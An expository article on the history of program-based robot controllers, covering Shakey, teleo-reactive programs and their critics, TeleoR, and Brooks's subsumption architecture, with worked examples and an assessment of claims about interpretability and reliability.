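# Early program-based robot controllers, from teleo-reactive programs to evolved control code

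## What a robot controller is, and what is claimed for writing it as a program

A robot controller is the software, or sometimes the circuitry, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Between the mid-1980s and about 2012, before deep learning, many researchers who built mobile robots wrote this software as an explicit program. Some used ordered lists of rules, stacks of simple behaviours, or rules with fuzzy conditions, and the teams behind the self-driving cars of the 2000s wrote very large bodies of code by hand. A few groups generated their programs with a compiler or simulated evolution. Each school claimed that its programs were easy to understand, reliable, or both. Machine-learning researchers now make similar claims for "programmatic policies", which are programs found by computer search and used in place of neural networks, so the older robots provide a rough test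 of the newer claims.

### The control loop

In the early 1990s, Nils Nilsson's group at Stanford University used a small wheeled robot. *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994), by Nilsson, describes its ring of 16 infrared sensors and ring of 16 sonar sensors, which measured the distance to surrounding objects. The robot took its commands over a radio modem from a Macintosh. A program controls such a robot by running a loop. It reads the 32 sensors (sense), picks an action such as "roll forward" or "turn left" (decide), and sends the command to the wheels (act). It then starts again with fresh readings, because the robot has moved. The loop's speed matters because a robot rolling at half a metre per second travels a metre on old readings if each loop takes two seconds.

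The middle step is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which a deterministic policy π maps each state s of the world to an action, π(s) = a, and a stochastic policy maps it to a probability for each action. A real robot observes only part of the state, and memory can fill some of the gap. For example, a sonar pulse may glance off a smooth wall and never return, so that the wall disappears from the readings. Gat (1998) points out in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the robot might then do well to remember that there was a wall a moment ago. For a robot, it is therefore useful to define a controller, or policy, slightly more widely, as the mapping from what the robot senses, and sometimes remembers, to what it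 does next.

Engineers build policies from a few standard parts. The simplest is the condition-action rule, such as "if anything is closer than 40 centimetres ahead, turn left". A finite-state machine adds a little memory by keeping the robot in one of several named modes, each with its own action, and switching between them when sensor readings meet set conditions. The robot might stay in "follow the wall" until something blocks the way, switch to "turn the corner", and switch back once the way is clear.

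A behaviour is a module that links some sensor readings directly to some actions and does one job, such as following a wall or avoiding obstacles. Two behaviours on the same robot will sooner or later conflict, for example when one outputs a right turn and the other a left. Arbitration is the method for deciding which behaviour or rule controls the robot at a given moment. The obvious choice is a fixed order of priority, with obstacle avoidance at the top.

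### Shakey, and the approach the later schools reacted against

Before the mid-1980s, the standard robot design required a great deal of computation between sensing and acting. The robot built a model of the world from its sensor data, planned a sequence of steps within that model, and then carried them out. Brooks (1991) named this the sense-model-plan-act framework in *Intelligence Without Reason*. Its best-known example is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972.

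Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, an optical range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors, linked by radio to a large computer in another part of the laboratory. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, calls the robot's surroundings "real, but contrived". The team painted the boxes and wedges a uniform red, grey or white, chose floor tiles with no markings that the camera could detect, and put dark moulding along the foot of the walls.

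The software's bottom layer contained low-level actions such as ROLL and TURN. The layer above contained intermediate-level actions, which were ready-made routines for jobs such as pushing a box or getting through a doorway. A planner called STRIPS arranged these routines into plans, and an executive called PLANEX supervised each plan as it ran.

Each intermediate-level action was a table of conditions and actions. Peter Hart, one of Shakey's builders, reproduces the table for going through a door in an account by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*. In plain words it reads:

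| Condition, tested from the top down | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is in front of the door and the door is open | Go through into the next room |
| The robot is near the door and the door is open | Line up with the door |
| The robot is near the door and its status is unknown | Take a picture of the door |
| The door is closed | Stop and return "fail" |
| Always true | Drive to a point near the door |

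The program scans down to the first true condition, carries out that action, and goes back to the top. It needs no special code for a robot that misses the doorway, because the robot is then no longer in front of the door, so a lower row becomes the first true one and the robot tries again. Since the robot could keep trying forever, the team added a "loop suppressor" to cut off fruitless repetition. Its simplest version counted how often the routine had already taken the same action.

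The conditions referred to Shakey's model of the world, which could be wrong. The designers accepted this. A wrong model would usually lead to a wrong action, which would often end with Shakey bumping into something or taking a new picture. Shakey would then correct its model, making the condition in a different row true.

PLANEX applied a similar idea to whole plans. STRIPS described each action by its preconditions and by the facts it makes true or false, and searched for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) stored the resulting plan in a "triangle table", which records the facts each step supplies to later steps. For any step i, the table gives the set of facts that must hold now for the plan to reach the goal from step i onward, which they called the i-th kernel.

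Suppose a robot must fetch a box from the next room, and the plan has two steps: go through the door, then push the box back through it. The plan has three kernels. The last is the goal, with the box in the first room. In the middle one, the robot and the box are both in the second room. In the earliest, the robot is in the first room and the box is in the second. PLANEX checked the kernels starting from the goal, executed the step for the first true one, and checked again. If somebody had already brought the box back, the robot stopped at once. If the push failed and the robot and the box were still in the second room, the robot pushed again. When no kernel was true, PLANEX called STRIPS to make a new plan.

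Nilsson later traced his interest in "reactive, yet purposive" systems to his work on triangle tables and intermediate-level actions. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) had proposed turning the tables into a general robot-programming language. His teleo-reactive programs of the 1990s keep the tables' scan from the goal downwards but repeat it continuously, whereas Shakey waited for each action to finish before scanning again.

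Many people turned away from Shakey's design. Brooks complained that Shakey and its peers ran "excruciatingly slowly", even with the largest computers available and carefully prepared rooms. He attributed most of the delay to perception and building world models, and relatively little to planning, but planning was slow too. When STRIPS could not draw on earlier plans, Fikes and colleagues recorded about 3 minutes to produce and store a four-step plan and about 14 minutes for a seven-step one.

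Shakey could take minutes to plan without harm because almost nothing around it moved in the meantime. Brooks mentions a "gremlin" who would secretly shift a block, perhaps once in a run of many hours. In a corridor with people in it, the same delay makes the design unworkable because, as Gat explains, the world can change during planning and make the finished plan useless. Gat also objects that one step with an unexpected outcome leaves the later steps running in the wrong situation. That seems less fair to Shakey, since PLANEX existed to catch such outcomes. But PLANEX caught them by consulting the model between actions, and the model's information was only as recent as the robot's last bump or picture.

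### The schools, 1986 to about 2012

The main alternatives appeared within about ten years of one another:

- 1985–86: Rodney Brooks at MIT publishes subsumption. Brooks (1985), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, sets out a controller whose higher layers override lower ones that keep running.
- 1986–88: Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling compile descriptions of goals into control circuits. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposes "universal plans", which fix in advance an action for every situation.
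- Around 1991: three groups, working more or less independently, combine fast feedback, a slow planner and a sequencer that connects the two. Gat's own group is one of them.
- 1992: John Koza's book *Genetic Programming* sets out a method for breeding programs, and researchers soon apply it to robots.
- 1993: SRI's robot Flakey runs on a fuzzy controller, whose rules can be partly true.
- 1994: Nilsson publishes the full account of teleo-reactive programs.
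- 2004–07: DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, holds two desert races and one urban race for driverless cars.

In 2012 a deep neural network won the best-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field's attention moved to learned systems.

### Programmatic policies and the case for them

Explicit programs came back as a reaction to those learned systems. A programmatic policy is a policy written as a program in a readable language and not stored as the weights of a neural network. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, put the difference precisely. In both cases a search algorithm looks through a class Π of candidate policies for the one that maximizes the expected total reward,

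E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where the R's are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If Π is a neural network design, the candidates are all the settings of its weights. If Π is a programming language, the candidates are all the programs that the language's grammar allows.

The policy is normally written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose commands and tests suit one kind of task. The language for Karel, a simulated robot on a grid, has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, pick up a marker), a few tests such as "is the square in front clear?", and the usual "if", "while" and "repeat". "If there is a marker here, pick it up and move" is a complete policy in this language. Whoever chooses the tests also chooses what the policy can observe, and so gives the search considerable help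 before it begins.

Most of the older controllers would count as programmatic policies under this definition. The main difference is that people usually wrote the older programs, whereas search algorithms usually generate the newer ones.

Advocates of programmatic policies make three claims for them. The first is that people can read and edit them. Saulières calls a policy "inherently understandable" if its form alone makes it interpretable, and counts rules, decision trees, equations and programs among such forms. The second is that they can be checked. A short program has an exact meaning, so an engineer or an automatic prover may be able to prove before the robot moves that, for example, the program never commands forward motion when the front sensor reads less than 20 centimetres. This is much harder for a large neural network. The third is that they generalize better than neural policies,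 meaning they keep working in conditions unlike those of their training. Rajabpour and colleagues cite four papers from 2018 to 2021 for this claim, but dispute much of the evidence for it.

### What "interpretable" and "reliable" can mean

Both words cover several different properties, and it is easy to show one of them and claim another.

A controller can be interpretable because its text is readable, so that someone who knows the language can explain what each line tests and commands, or because its behaviour is predictable, so that the reader can tell from the text what the robot will do in a given place. Rajabpour and colleagues print a short program for a simulated racing car that is readable but mostly not predictable. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, the program moves the engine-speed reading towards 0.44, and otherwise towards 0.40. But the command is a sum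 of three terms, one of which multiplies the latest change in engine speed by 48.79. The method behind such programs finds these constants by numerical search, and it is hard to see how a reader could tell from the text how the car would behave on a sharp bend if 48.79 were changed to 40.

A third property is being safe to edit, which depends on the links between a controller's parts. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, make this point about finite-state machines, long the standard structure for switching between tasks. A machine that reacts quickly to many events needs many transitions between its modes, and an engineer who removes one mode must revise every transition that led to it. The change may therefore break the robot even if each mode is easy to read.

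"Reliable" is more ambiguous, with at least four meanings. The strongest in form is that the controller provably reaches its goal, but such proofs depend on conditions. Nilsson's, for instance, assumes no errors in sensing or execution, and the sonar pulse that never comes back violates that assumption.

A more modest meaning is that the controller recovers from disturbance. When somebody moves the box or blocks the corridor and an action fails, the robot carries on from wherever it now is, as Shakey did with its kernels. Nilsson claims this for his programs too, provided actions have their normal effects often enough, but he doesn't define "often enough".

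Generalization means working in an unfamiliar setting, whereas recovery means continuing after a disturbance in a familiar one. Papers often use "robust" for both, but a controller that recovers well from shoves may have no rule that fits a new building with glass walls and different lighting.

Finally, a controller is reliable in the everyday sense if it rarely fails over long operation. Gat uses the word this way when he counts trials completed without a failure. Establishing this kind of reliability takes many trials, since a robot that fails once in a hundred runs will usually complete ten without failing.

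## Teleo-reactive programs

A teleo-reactive (T-R) program, as Nilsson defined it in 1994, is an ordered list of condition-action rules with the goal at the top:

```
K1 → a1
K2 → a2
...
Km → am
```

K1 is the goal, and its action a1 is normally "do nothing". The other conditions can test the latest sensor readings or a stored model of the world. At every moment the robot performs the action of the first true condition, so each rule implicitly requires all earlier conditions to be false.

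Most of the actions are durative, meaning that they don't end by themselves. "Move" is durative, while "move forward one metre" is discrete. A durative action continues until its condition becomes false or a higher one becomes true.

This differs from ordinary programming, where a program that calls a subroutine waits for it to finish. Waiting is awkward for a robot because the subroutine may encounter a situation its programmer never considered, and the calling program can regain control only through interrupts written in advance. Nilsson borrowed an alternative from control engineering and called it "circuit semantics". Running a T-R program amounts to building an electrical circuit, real or imaginary, that continuously computes every condition as a signal, and these signals switch actions on and off.

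An action can also be another T-R program. The calling program keeps evaluating its conditions while the called program runs. According to Nilsson (2001), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs and the Triple-Tower Architecture*, a called program may continue only while the relevant condition holds in every program above it. A change in a condition three levels up can immediately stop every program below it.

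Nilsson's group had no such circuits, so they used rapid sampling instead. They wrote the rules as conditional statements in LISP, divided each durative action into very short increments, and reran the whole list from the top after each increment. Nilsson recommended the formalism only where events in the world are slow compared with the computation.

### Grabbing a bar

Nilsson's first example is a simulated robot that has to grab a bar lying somewhere on a flat surface. The bar's midline is the line through its centre at a right angle to the bar.

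| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grabbing the bar | Do nothing |
| 2 | Close enough to grab the bar at its centre, and facing it | Grab |
| 3 | On the midline and facing the bar | Move |
| 4 | On the midline | Rotate |
| 5 | Facing a part of the midline from which it could approach the bar | Move |
| 6 | Always true | Rotate |

Suppose the robot starts well off to one side, facing away. Only rule 6 applies, so the robot rotates until it faces a suitable part of the midline. Rule 5 then drives it there. Once the robot is on the midline, rule 4 turns it towards the bar, rule 3 brings it within reach, and rule 2 closes the gripper.

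If another robot drags the bar a metre sideways while ours is approaching under rule 3, our robot is no longer on the midline. The conditions of rules 3 and 4 are then both false, so it goes back to rule 5 or 6 and lines itself up again. The program has no code specifically for moving bars, and it needs none for lucky changes either. If the other robot drops the bar right in front of ours while ours is still rotating under rule 6, rule 2 becomes the first rule whose condition is true, and our robot skips the approach and grabs the bar.

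Nilsson assumes that the conditions have some hysteresis, meaning that a condition becomes true at one threshold and false again only at a slightly looser one. Without hysteresis, a robot at the edge of the midline could switch back and forth between two rules.

### Programs with parameters

A program for one bar would be of little use if each new bar needed another, so Nilsson let rules contain variables. His program for driving to a location is three lines long (T means "always true"):

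```
goto(loc)
  equal(position, loc)                    → nil
  equal(heading, course(position, loc))   → move
  T                                       → rotate
```

The function *course* gives the direction of the straight line from the robot to the goal. If the robot is at (0, 0), facing along the x-axis, and the goal is at (3, 4), the course is the angle whose tangent is 4/3, or 53.1°. The third rule turns the robot to that heading, and the second then drives it forward.

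Somebody now pushes the robot to (2, 1) without turning it. The goal is 1 metre across and 3 metres up, so the course is now 71.6°. The robot's heading is still 53.1°, so the second condition is false and the third rule turns the robot another 18.4° before it drives on. If a user changes the goal at this point by resetting *loc* to (2, 5), the course becomes 90° and the robot turns to that heading.

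On a real robot, "equal" must mean "equal within some tolerance", and continuous checking helps again. Suppose the tolerance is 2° and the robot sets off 1° off course with 5 metres to go. If it followed the discrete instruction "turn 53.1° and drive 5 metres", it would miss by about 9 centimetres. Under *goto*, the goal is 2° off the robot's heading by the halfway point. Any further drift makes the second condition false, so the robot corrects its heading.

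*Goto* drives straight into anything in the way. The program *amble* calls it, and also calls itself:

```
amble(loc)
  equal(position, loc)        → nil
  clear-path(position, loc)   → goto(loc)
  T                           → amble(new-point(position, loc))
```

If a cabinet blocks the line from (0, 0) to (3, 4), *new-point* supplies a point off to the side, say (0, 4), and *amble* calls itself with that point as a temporary goal. The way there is clear, so the robot drives up the y-axis. Suppose that at (0, 2) it has passed the corner of the cabinet and has a clear line to (3, 4). The outer program has kept checking its own conditions, and the condition of its second rule is now true, so the robot abandons the detour and turns to 33.7°, straight towards the real goal. It would do the same if somebody moved the cabinet out of the way.

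Much of the navigation depends on computing *clear-path* and *new-point*, which Nilsson assumes the robot can do. In his 2001 paper, he explains in more detail where such conditions come from. In the paper's example, a robot hand stacks blocks, and the sensors report only which block is on which and what the hand is holding. Separate perceptual rules derive other facts from these readings. For instance, a block is "clear" if nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it. The T-R programs test these derived facts, and the software deletes a fact as soon as the sensor readings stop supporting it.

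### Why the program should reach its goal

Nilsson advises programmers to work backwards from the goal, K1, by first looking for an action that could achieve it. K2 is then the weakest condition under which continuing that action will eventually make K1 true. Logicians call K2 the "regression" of K1 through the action. The programmer next looks for an action that makes K2 true, and so on down the list.

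Three definitions follow from this:

- A program has the *regression property* if every condition Ki below the first is the regression of some higher condition Kj through the action ai.
- It is *complete* if K1 ∨ K2 ∨ … ∨ Km is a tautology, meaning that at least one condition is true in any situation whatever. Ending the list with T guarantees this.
- It is *universal* if it is complete and has the regression property.

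A universal program always achieves its goal if there are no errors in sensing or execution. Nilsson calls this "easy to see" and gives no proof, but the steps are worth writing out:

1. Since the program is complete, some condition is true now. Call the first true one Ki. Its action ai is running.
2. If i = 1, the robot has reached the goal.
3. If i is greater than 1, the regression property implies that ai will make some higher condition true if it runs for long enough.
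4. It does run for long enough, because Ki stays true until a higher condition takes over.
5. The number of the first true rule therefore falls. It can fall at most m − 1 times before it reaches 1.

For the bar program, that means at most five changes of rule.

Step 1 depends on accurate sensing, because a robot that wrongly registers a bar in its gripper will stop at rule 1 and do nothing. Step 3 depends on the actions working and nobody interfering.

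Step 4 can fail even when nothing outside the program goes wrong, if the programmer chooses a condition that the action itself makes false. Nilsson warns about conditions that are more restrictive than necessary, and adds that they cannot occur in a program with the regression property. This is true by definition, but the mistake is easy to make. *Thinking about TeleoR programming*, a guide to a later extension of his language, gives an example in which a robot arm is building a tower. One rule applies when the tower needs a certain block and that block is clear, and its action is to move the block to the tower. The block stops counting as clear as soon as the arm lifts it, so the rule switches off with the block in mid-air, and no other rule's condition is true.

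The guide's corrected program still lacks Nilsson's regression property. It alternates between a rule that adds a block to the tower and one that uncovers the next block, so the number of the first true rule goes up as well as down. The guide argues that the program succeeds because each action normally brings the blocks closer to the finished tower. This seems sound, but the programmer has to find a suitable measure of "closer", whereas in Nilsson's version the order of the rules supplies it. Later work, such as *Temporal Logic Semantics for Teleo-Reactive Robotic Agent Programs* (2019), gives T-R programs a formal semantics, which makes such arguments more precise.

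Nilsson's looser claim, that setbacks merely delay the goal, holds only if actions "usually" work. He doesn't quantify "usually", but notes that a probabilistic analysis is possible. For a crude estimate, suppose that each action in the bar program succeeds with probability p and moves the robot up one rule, and that each failure sends it back to rule 6. The robot then needs five successes in a row, which takes (1/p⁵ − 1)/(1 − p) actions on average. This is about 7 actions at p = 0.9, 62 at p = 0.5, and about 3,900 at p = 0.2.

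In this model the robot eventually reaches the bar for any p above zero, so a guarantee of eventual success is fairly weak. The model is also optimistic because it treats failures as independent. If the gripper slips because the bar is too smooth, it will probably slip next time too.

### What Nilsson's group tried

The group tested the language first on simulated robots. Their simulator, Botworld, models a flat space containing bars and several robots, each with its own program. The robots can grab, turn and connect bars, and the group wrote T-R programs to make them build structures such as a triangle. A robot stayed inactive while its structure was intact and resumed work if anything disturbed the structure. If another robot had done part of the job, the first robot continued from there.

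The conditions in these programs referred to a model that the robot built from present and past sensor readings. Nilsson thought it was dangerous to let actions write to that model directly. The program would then react partly to its own output, and such positive feedback can make a system unstable.

The real robot, a small wheeled machine with 32 range sensors, ran programs for simple office tasks, such as following a wall or a corridor. The group developed these programs on the manufacturer's simulator and had to change very little when moving them to the robot. According to Nilsson, the robot kept going despite occasional extreme errors in its sonar and infrared readings, adapted to people walking in the hallways, and coped with deliberate attempts to confuse it.

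These results are encouraging, particularly those with range errors, which violate an assumption of the proof. But the paper does not report the number of runs or a failure rate, or compare T-R programs with another kind of controller, and Nilsson calls the experiments preliminary. They support the claim that T-R programs can recover from disturbances, though they are little help in estimating how often a robot would complete its task.

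### Building the circuit at run time

Several of Nilsson's contemporaries also turned programs into circuits, but before the robot started. Their compilers therefore had to provide for every contingency, including many that would never arise on a given run. Nilsson cites Matthew Ginsberg's objection that in some domains there are far too many likely situations for this.

A T-R program fills in its variables at run time and builds only the circuitry that the current values require. For example, a programmer can't know how many detours within detours a cluttered room will need, so a circuit fixed in advance would have to contain enough copies of *amble* for the worst case. A T-R program instead creates a new copy when the path is blocked and can discard it when the path clears. Nilsson could therefore claim that his programs were both universal and compact.

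The circuitry of a T-R program can be much smaller than circuitry that covers every contingency and still be large. Katz (1998), also at Stanford, wrote that it "suffers from complexity growth" and proposed a representation to simplify it.

Nilsson says the formalism's major limitation is the computing time it needs. A T-R program keeps evaluating all its conditions, at every level, although most are irrelevant at any given moment or have values that a programmer could have predicted. He describes this as trading computing time for ease of programming, and thinks the trade is worthwhile only in certain applications, such as the middle level of robot control, between the planner and the motor feedback loops.

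Continuous evaluation soon became a problem for Nilsson's own group. *Desarrollo automatizado de sistemas Teleo-Reactivos a partir de objetivos* (Morales Illán, 2016), a doctoral thesis that reprints a systematic review of the T-R literature, describes a system that Scott Benson and Nilsson published in 1995, in which planning software built and extended large trees of T-R rules. Evaluating a whole tree continuously was often impractical, so they used a heuristic that usually picked the same action as a full evaluation would.

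### Lee and Durfee's objections

Within the year, Lee and Durfee (1994) published a criticism of T-R programs and proposed their own formalism, Structured Circuit Semantics, to fix what they saw as three faults. Morales Illán summarizes these faults.

The most basic objection is about timing. Real computers don't evaluate conditions continuously. There is a lag between sensing, deciding and acting, and Nilsson doesn't make clear whether an action can be interrupted partway. An action that updates the world model might conflict with an update from the sensors, so that the result depends on which came first. Lee and Durfee responded by checking conditions only between "atomic" actions, each of which runs to completion.

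Nilsson had partly anticipated this by limiting the formalism to worlds that change slowly. By 2001 he had also moved somewhat closer to his critics' position, since the pick-up and put-down actions in his block-stacking example are "ballistic": once started, they run until they succeed or fail.

TeleoR, an extension of Nilsson's language that Clark and Robinson (2015) set out in *Robotic agent programming in TeleoR*, addresses these problems more fully. New sensor facts arrive in batches, the rest of the program pauses while a batch is added, and the rules are then evaluated afresh (Clark and Robinson, 2021, *TeleoR User Guide*). This stops sensor updates from colliding with rule evaluation, but the lag remains because the robot's facts are only as fresh as the latest batch.

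Lee and Durfee also found the order of the rules too rigid. When two actions are possible, a T-R program always picks the one higher in the list, even if the other would be more useful at the time. Their formalism let a programmer write "do best", "do first" or "do any". The objection applies more to plain lists of rules than to the branching trees Nilsson's paper also describes, where the robot can follow whichever branch it estimates will take the least effort.

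TeleoR handles a related problem, in which strict rule order makes the robot switch back and forth between actions. For example, a robot might turn while it sees a bottle on its left and drive straight once the bottle is in the centre of its view. Because it stops turning at the exact boundary between left and centre, a slight drift puts the bottle on the left again, and the robot "flutters" along the boundary. To prevent this, a TeleoR programmer can add a *commit_while* clause, which keeps the turning rule active until the bottle is dead centre.

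Commitment has a drawback, which *Thinking about TeleoR programming* describes. If somebody takes the bottle away during the turn, the committed robot keeps driving and turning towards nothing, and if somebody moves the bottle to the other side, the robot turns the wrong way. The programmer has to write a more careful clause that releases the rule in such cases. Commitment thus gives up some of the automatic recovery that made T-R programs attractive.

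The hardest objection to answer is that the robot may repeat a failed action forever. If the action changes none of the conditions, the program selects the same rule again. Nilsson's 1994 paper describes no equivalent of Shakey's loop suppressor. Lee and Durfee wanted actions to report success or failure, so that a program could handle a failed action as ordinary software handles an error.

TeleoR lets a programmer have the system wait for an action's effect and restart the action if none appears. The programmer can also write timed sequences, such as repeatedly turning for 7 seconds and then driving for 2 to search for a bottle that is out of sight. These remedies help when a retry or a change of position is enough, but if the cause persists, as with the smooth bar, somebody still has to foresee the failure and write a rule for it.

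TeleoR also lets a program keep avoiding something while it pursues its goal, which Nilsson had listed as future work. Programmers put "exception rules" at the top of the list, above the goal. One such rule makes a bottle-collecting robot steer clear of another robot nearby. The actions of these rules don't need to make a higher condition true, so the argument for universal programs covers only the ordinary rules below them. Someone has to show separately that the exceptions end.

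Other additions support multiple tasks or robots. Clark (2015), in *Programming Robotic Agents*, highlights a mechanism that lets several tasks share robot arms without blocking one another indefinitely. Communication between robots has been harder to add. Sánchez, Álvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding statecharts into Teleo-Reactive programs to model interactions between agents*, consider the basic formalism error-prone when agents interact often, so they combine it with statecharts, an elaborate form of finite-state machine.

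### Uptake

The systematic review reprinted by Morales Illán, first published online in 2012, gives a fair idea of how far the formalism spread. A search of seven databases for work published between 1994 and 2011 returned 316 results, of which 126 were considered potentially useful and 53 were kept.

The largest group, 23 of the 53, used T-R programs in artificial intelligence research, much of it on learning or evolving the programs automatically. Another 14 took the formalism as a model for something else, such as rules for reconfiguring software. Only 12 dealt with building reactive systems, and 10 defined or extended the formalism itself. (Some studies fall into more than one group.)

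The 12 include applications outside robotics, such as network management, medical workflows and an environmental monitoring system that was still at the specification stage. A team at Graz used T-R programs for soccer-playing robots but reported little beyond "promising results". John Zelek's mobile robots, which ran an extended version called TR+, navigated around newly discovered obstacles. The review also counts autonomous underwater vehicles that surveyed the ocean, although by its own account their control system was influenced by Nilsson's approach but did not strictly follow it.

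The reviewers, who wrote two of the 53 studies themselves, call the approach "an important technological breakthrough", which seems generous on this evidence. They say that research on its systematic use was "still in its infancy", 18 years after Nilsson's paper. Most of the software they found consisted of interpreters that engineers could not reuse in other projects, and they asked for reusable code, validation tools and catalogues of tested programs.

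## Subsumption and behaviour-based control

A teleo-reactive program has one list of rules and runs one action at a time. A controller in Brooks's subsumption architecture instead consists of many small programs that run simultaneously, and the robot's behaviour depends largely on how the programmer has wired them together.

Shakey's sense-model-plan-act design divided the software by function, so every piece had to exist before the robot could do anything, and a change to one piece could force changes to its neighbours. Brooks instead divided it by the robot's observable behaviour. He listed eight "levels of competence", which start with avoiding contact with objects (level 0), wandering (level 1), exploring (level 2) and building maps (level 3), and end with reasoning about how objects behave (level 7). Each level has its own layer of control software, which relies on the layers beneath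 it. By 1986 he had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

### Modules and wires

The basic unit is a module, a finite-state machine with timers and a few data registers. In each state it sends a message, stores a value, tests its stored values to choose between two next states, or waits until a message arrives or a delay ends. Sixteen states were more than enough for every module Brooks had written.

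Modules communicate only through wires, which run from one module's output to the inputs of others. The modules share no memory and do not acknowledge messages. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new message overwrites any that the module has not yet read. Brooks says this happens "quite often". For sensor data, the loss is mostly harmless because the robot needs the newest reading.

A higher layer takes control of a lower one through extra wires, in one of two ways:

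- *Suppression* acts on a module's input. A message on the new wire replaces whatever arrives on the usual wire, and the module treats it as ordinary input.
- *Inhibition* acts on a module's output. A message on the new wire blocks the output and puts nothing in its place.

Both effects are temporary. In the 1986 version, the programmer set a fixed duration for each override. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which an override lasts for two clock ticks, each 0.04 seconds long on most of the robots. The higher layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stops, the lower layer's messages get through again after about 0.08 seconds.

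### Allen's three layers

Brooks's first robot, Allen, was about 43 centimetres wide and had a ring of 12 sonar sensors. A computer elsewhere in the laboratory simulated the network of modules and sent commands by radio.

The bottom layer, *avoid*, starts with a module that turns the sonar readings into a map of the obstacles around the robot. A second module treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away. The force falls with the square of the distance, and the module adds all the forces as vectors. If a person stands half a metre in front of the robot and a wall is one metre to its left, the person pushes the robot straight back with a force of 1/0.5² = 4, and the wall pushes it to the right with a force of 1/1² = 1. The sum is a force of about 4.1, pointing backwards and 14° towards the robot's right. If the total is large enough, the Runaway module commands the robot to turn in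 that direction and move.

A separate halt reflex, the Collide module, uses the same map and sends a "halt" message whenever something is directly ahead. It works without information about whether the robot is moving, because the message has no effect on a stationary robot.

With this layer alone, Allen moved to an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives.

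In the second layer, *wander*, one module picks a random heading about every ten seconds. Another, Avoid, treats this heading as an attractive force, adds it to the repulsive force from the bottom layer, and sends the wheels the resulting command, which suppresses Runaway's. Allen still steers around obstacles because the sum includes their repulsion, and the halt reflex works as before.

The third layer, *explore*, becomes active when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. A module called Whenlook inhibits wandering, so that the robot stands still while it looks for a corridor of free space. Brooks planned to use stereo cameras for this but used a sonar-based program instead. A path-planning module then sends the corridor's heading to Avoid, suppressing the random headings from wandering. Since Avoid may steer the robot off this heading, the path planner uses wheel rotations to estimate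 where the robot has gone and sends corrections.

If the top layer produces no output, perhaps because its computation is too slow, it stops suppressing the layer below, and Allen goes back to wandering. Brooks considered this a major source of robustness, but it only helps when a failed layer stops producing output. A layer that keeps sending bad headings stays in control, although the obstacle forces and the halt reflex limit the damage.

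A sonar error sometimes placed Allen's goal behind a wall. The robot then drove towards the goal until the wall's repulsion almost cancelled the goal's attraction, and stopped. The whenlook module detected that the robot was idle and started a new search for a corridor. Brooks therefore had a remedy for the endless repetition that troubled teleo-reactive programs, although the new search could still choose another goal behind the wall.

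Brooks reports that the physical robot ran for several hours without hitting any fixed or moving obstacles, though he adds that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". The paper doesn't give the number of trials. The explore layer was unfinished, so the evidence is strongest for the two lower layers.

### Genghis

Genghis was a six-legged robot weighing about one kilogram. Each leg had one motor to swing it forwards and backwards and another to lift it. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes how he built Genghis's controller in eight stages. Each stage added state machines and wires without changing the existing ones.

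| Stage | Machines added | Total | What the robot gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up | 12 (2 per leg) | 12 | Holds its legs in position |
| Simple walk | 20 (3 per leg, 2 shared) | 32 | Walks without sensing the ground |
| Force balancing | 12 (2 per leg) | 44 | Eases off a leg that meets too much force |
| Leg lifting | 6 (1 per leg) | 50 | Lifts a leg higher after it meets an obstacle |
| Whiskers | 2 | 52 | Detects obstacles before the front legs hit them |
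| Pitch stabilization | 2 | 54 | Sags less on steep slopes |
| Prowling | 2 | 56 | Walks only when something warm moves nearby |
| Steered prowling | 1 | 57 | Follows a slowly walking person |

The simple walk needs 32 machines, but 30 of these are six identical copies of a five-machine leg controller. A programmer therefore has to understand only seven different machines, the five in the leg controller and the two that the legs share.

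A step begins when the first shared machine sends a "lift" message to a leg. The leg's own machines raise it, detect that it is up, and swing it forward. The second shared machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and tells the legs to move slightly so that the sum returns to zero. With one leg well forward, the others have to move backward, which pushes the body forward because they are on the ground. The raised leg's own controller suppresses the backward command. Finally, another machine lowers the leg.

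No machine contains an instruction to move the body forward. To change the gait, Brooks only had to replace the machine that sends the "lift" messages. One version lifts three legs together every 1.2 seconds, and another lifts a single leg every 0.4 seconds.

Brooks measured some of the improvements by having the robot walk over an obstacle 5 centimetres high. Force balancing reduced the standard deviation of the pitch readings from 3.59 to 2.33 and that of the roll readings from 0.62 to 0.45. But when the robot tilted steeply, the legs at its lower end carried the most weight, so force balancing made them give way and the robot tilted further. Brooks left the force-balancing machines unchanged and added two more that inhibit them during steep tilts. This reduced the standard deviation of pitch to 1.92 and left that of roll about the same.

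This is good evidence that he could improve a working controller by adding to it, at least on one obstacle. It also shows a drawback of the method, since part of the final network exists only to correct another part.

### The Behavior Language

Wiring dozens of state machines by hand is laborious, so Brooks designed a language that generates them. Brooks (1990), in *The Behavior Language; User's Guide*, builds it around "whenever" rules. A halt reflex might look like this:

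```
(whenever (received? range)
  (if (< range 20)
      (output halt 1)))
```

One rule checks each new range reading as it arrives and sends a "halt" message if the reading is below 20. A compiler turns each rule into one state machine, and all the rules run in parallel. A second compiler translates the machines into code for a particular processor. These programs ran on processors with as little as 128 bytes of memory.

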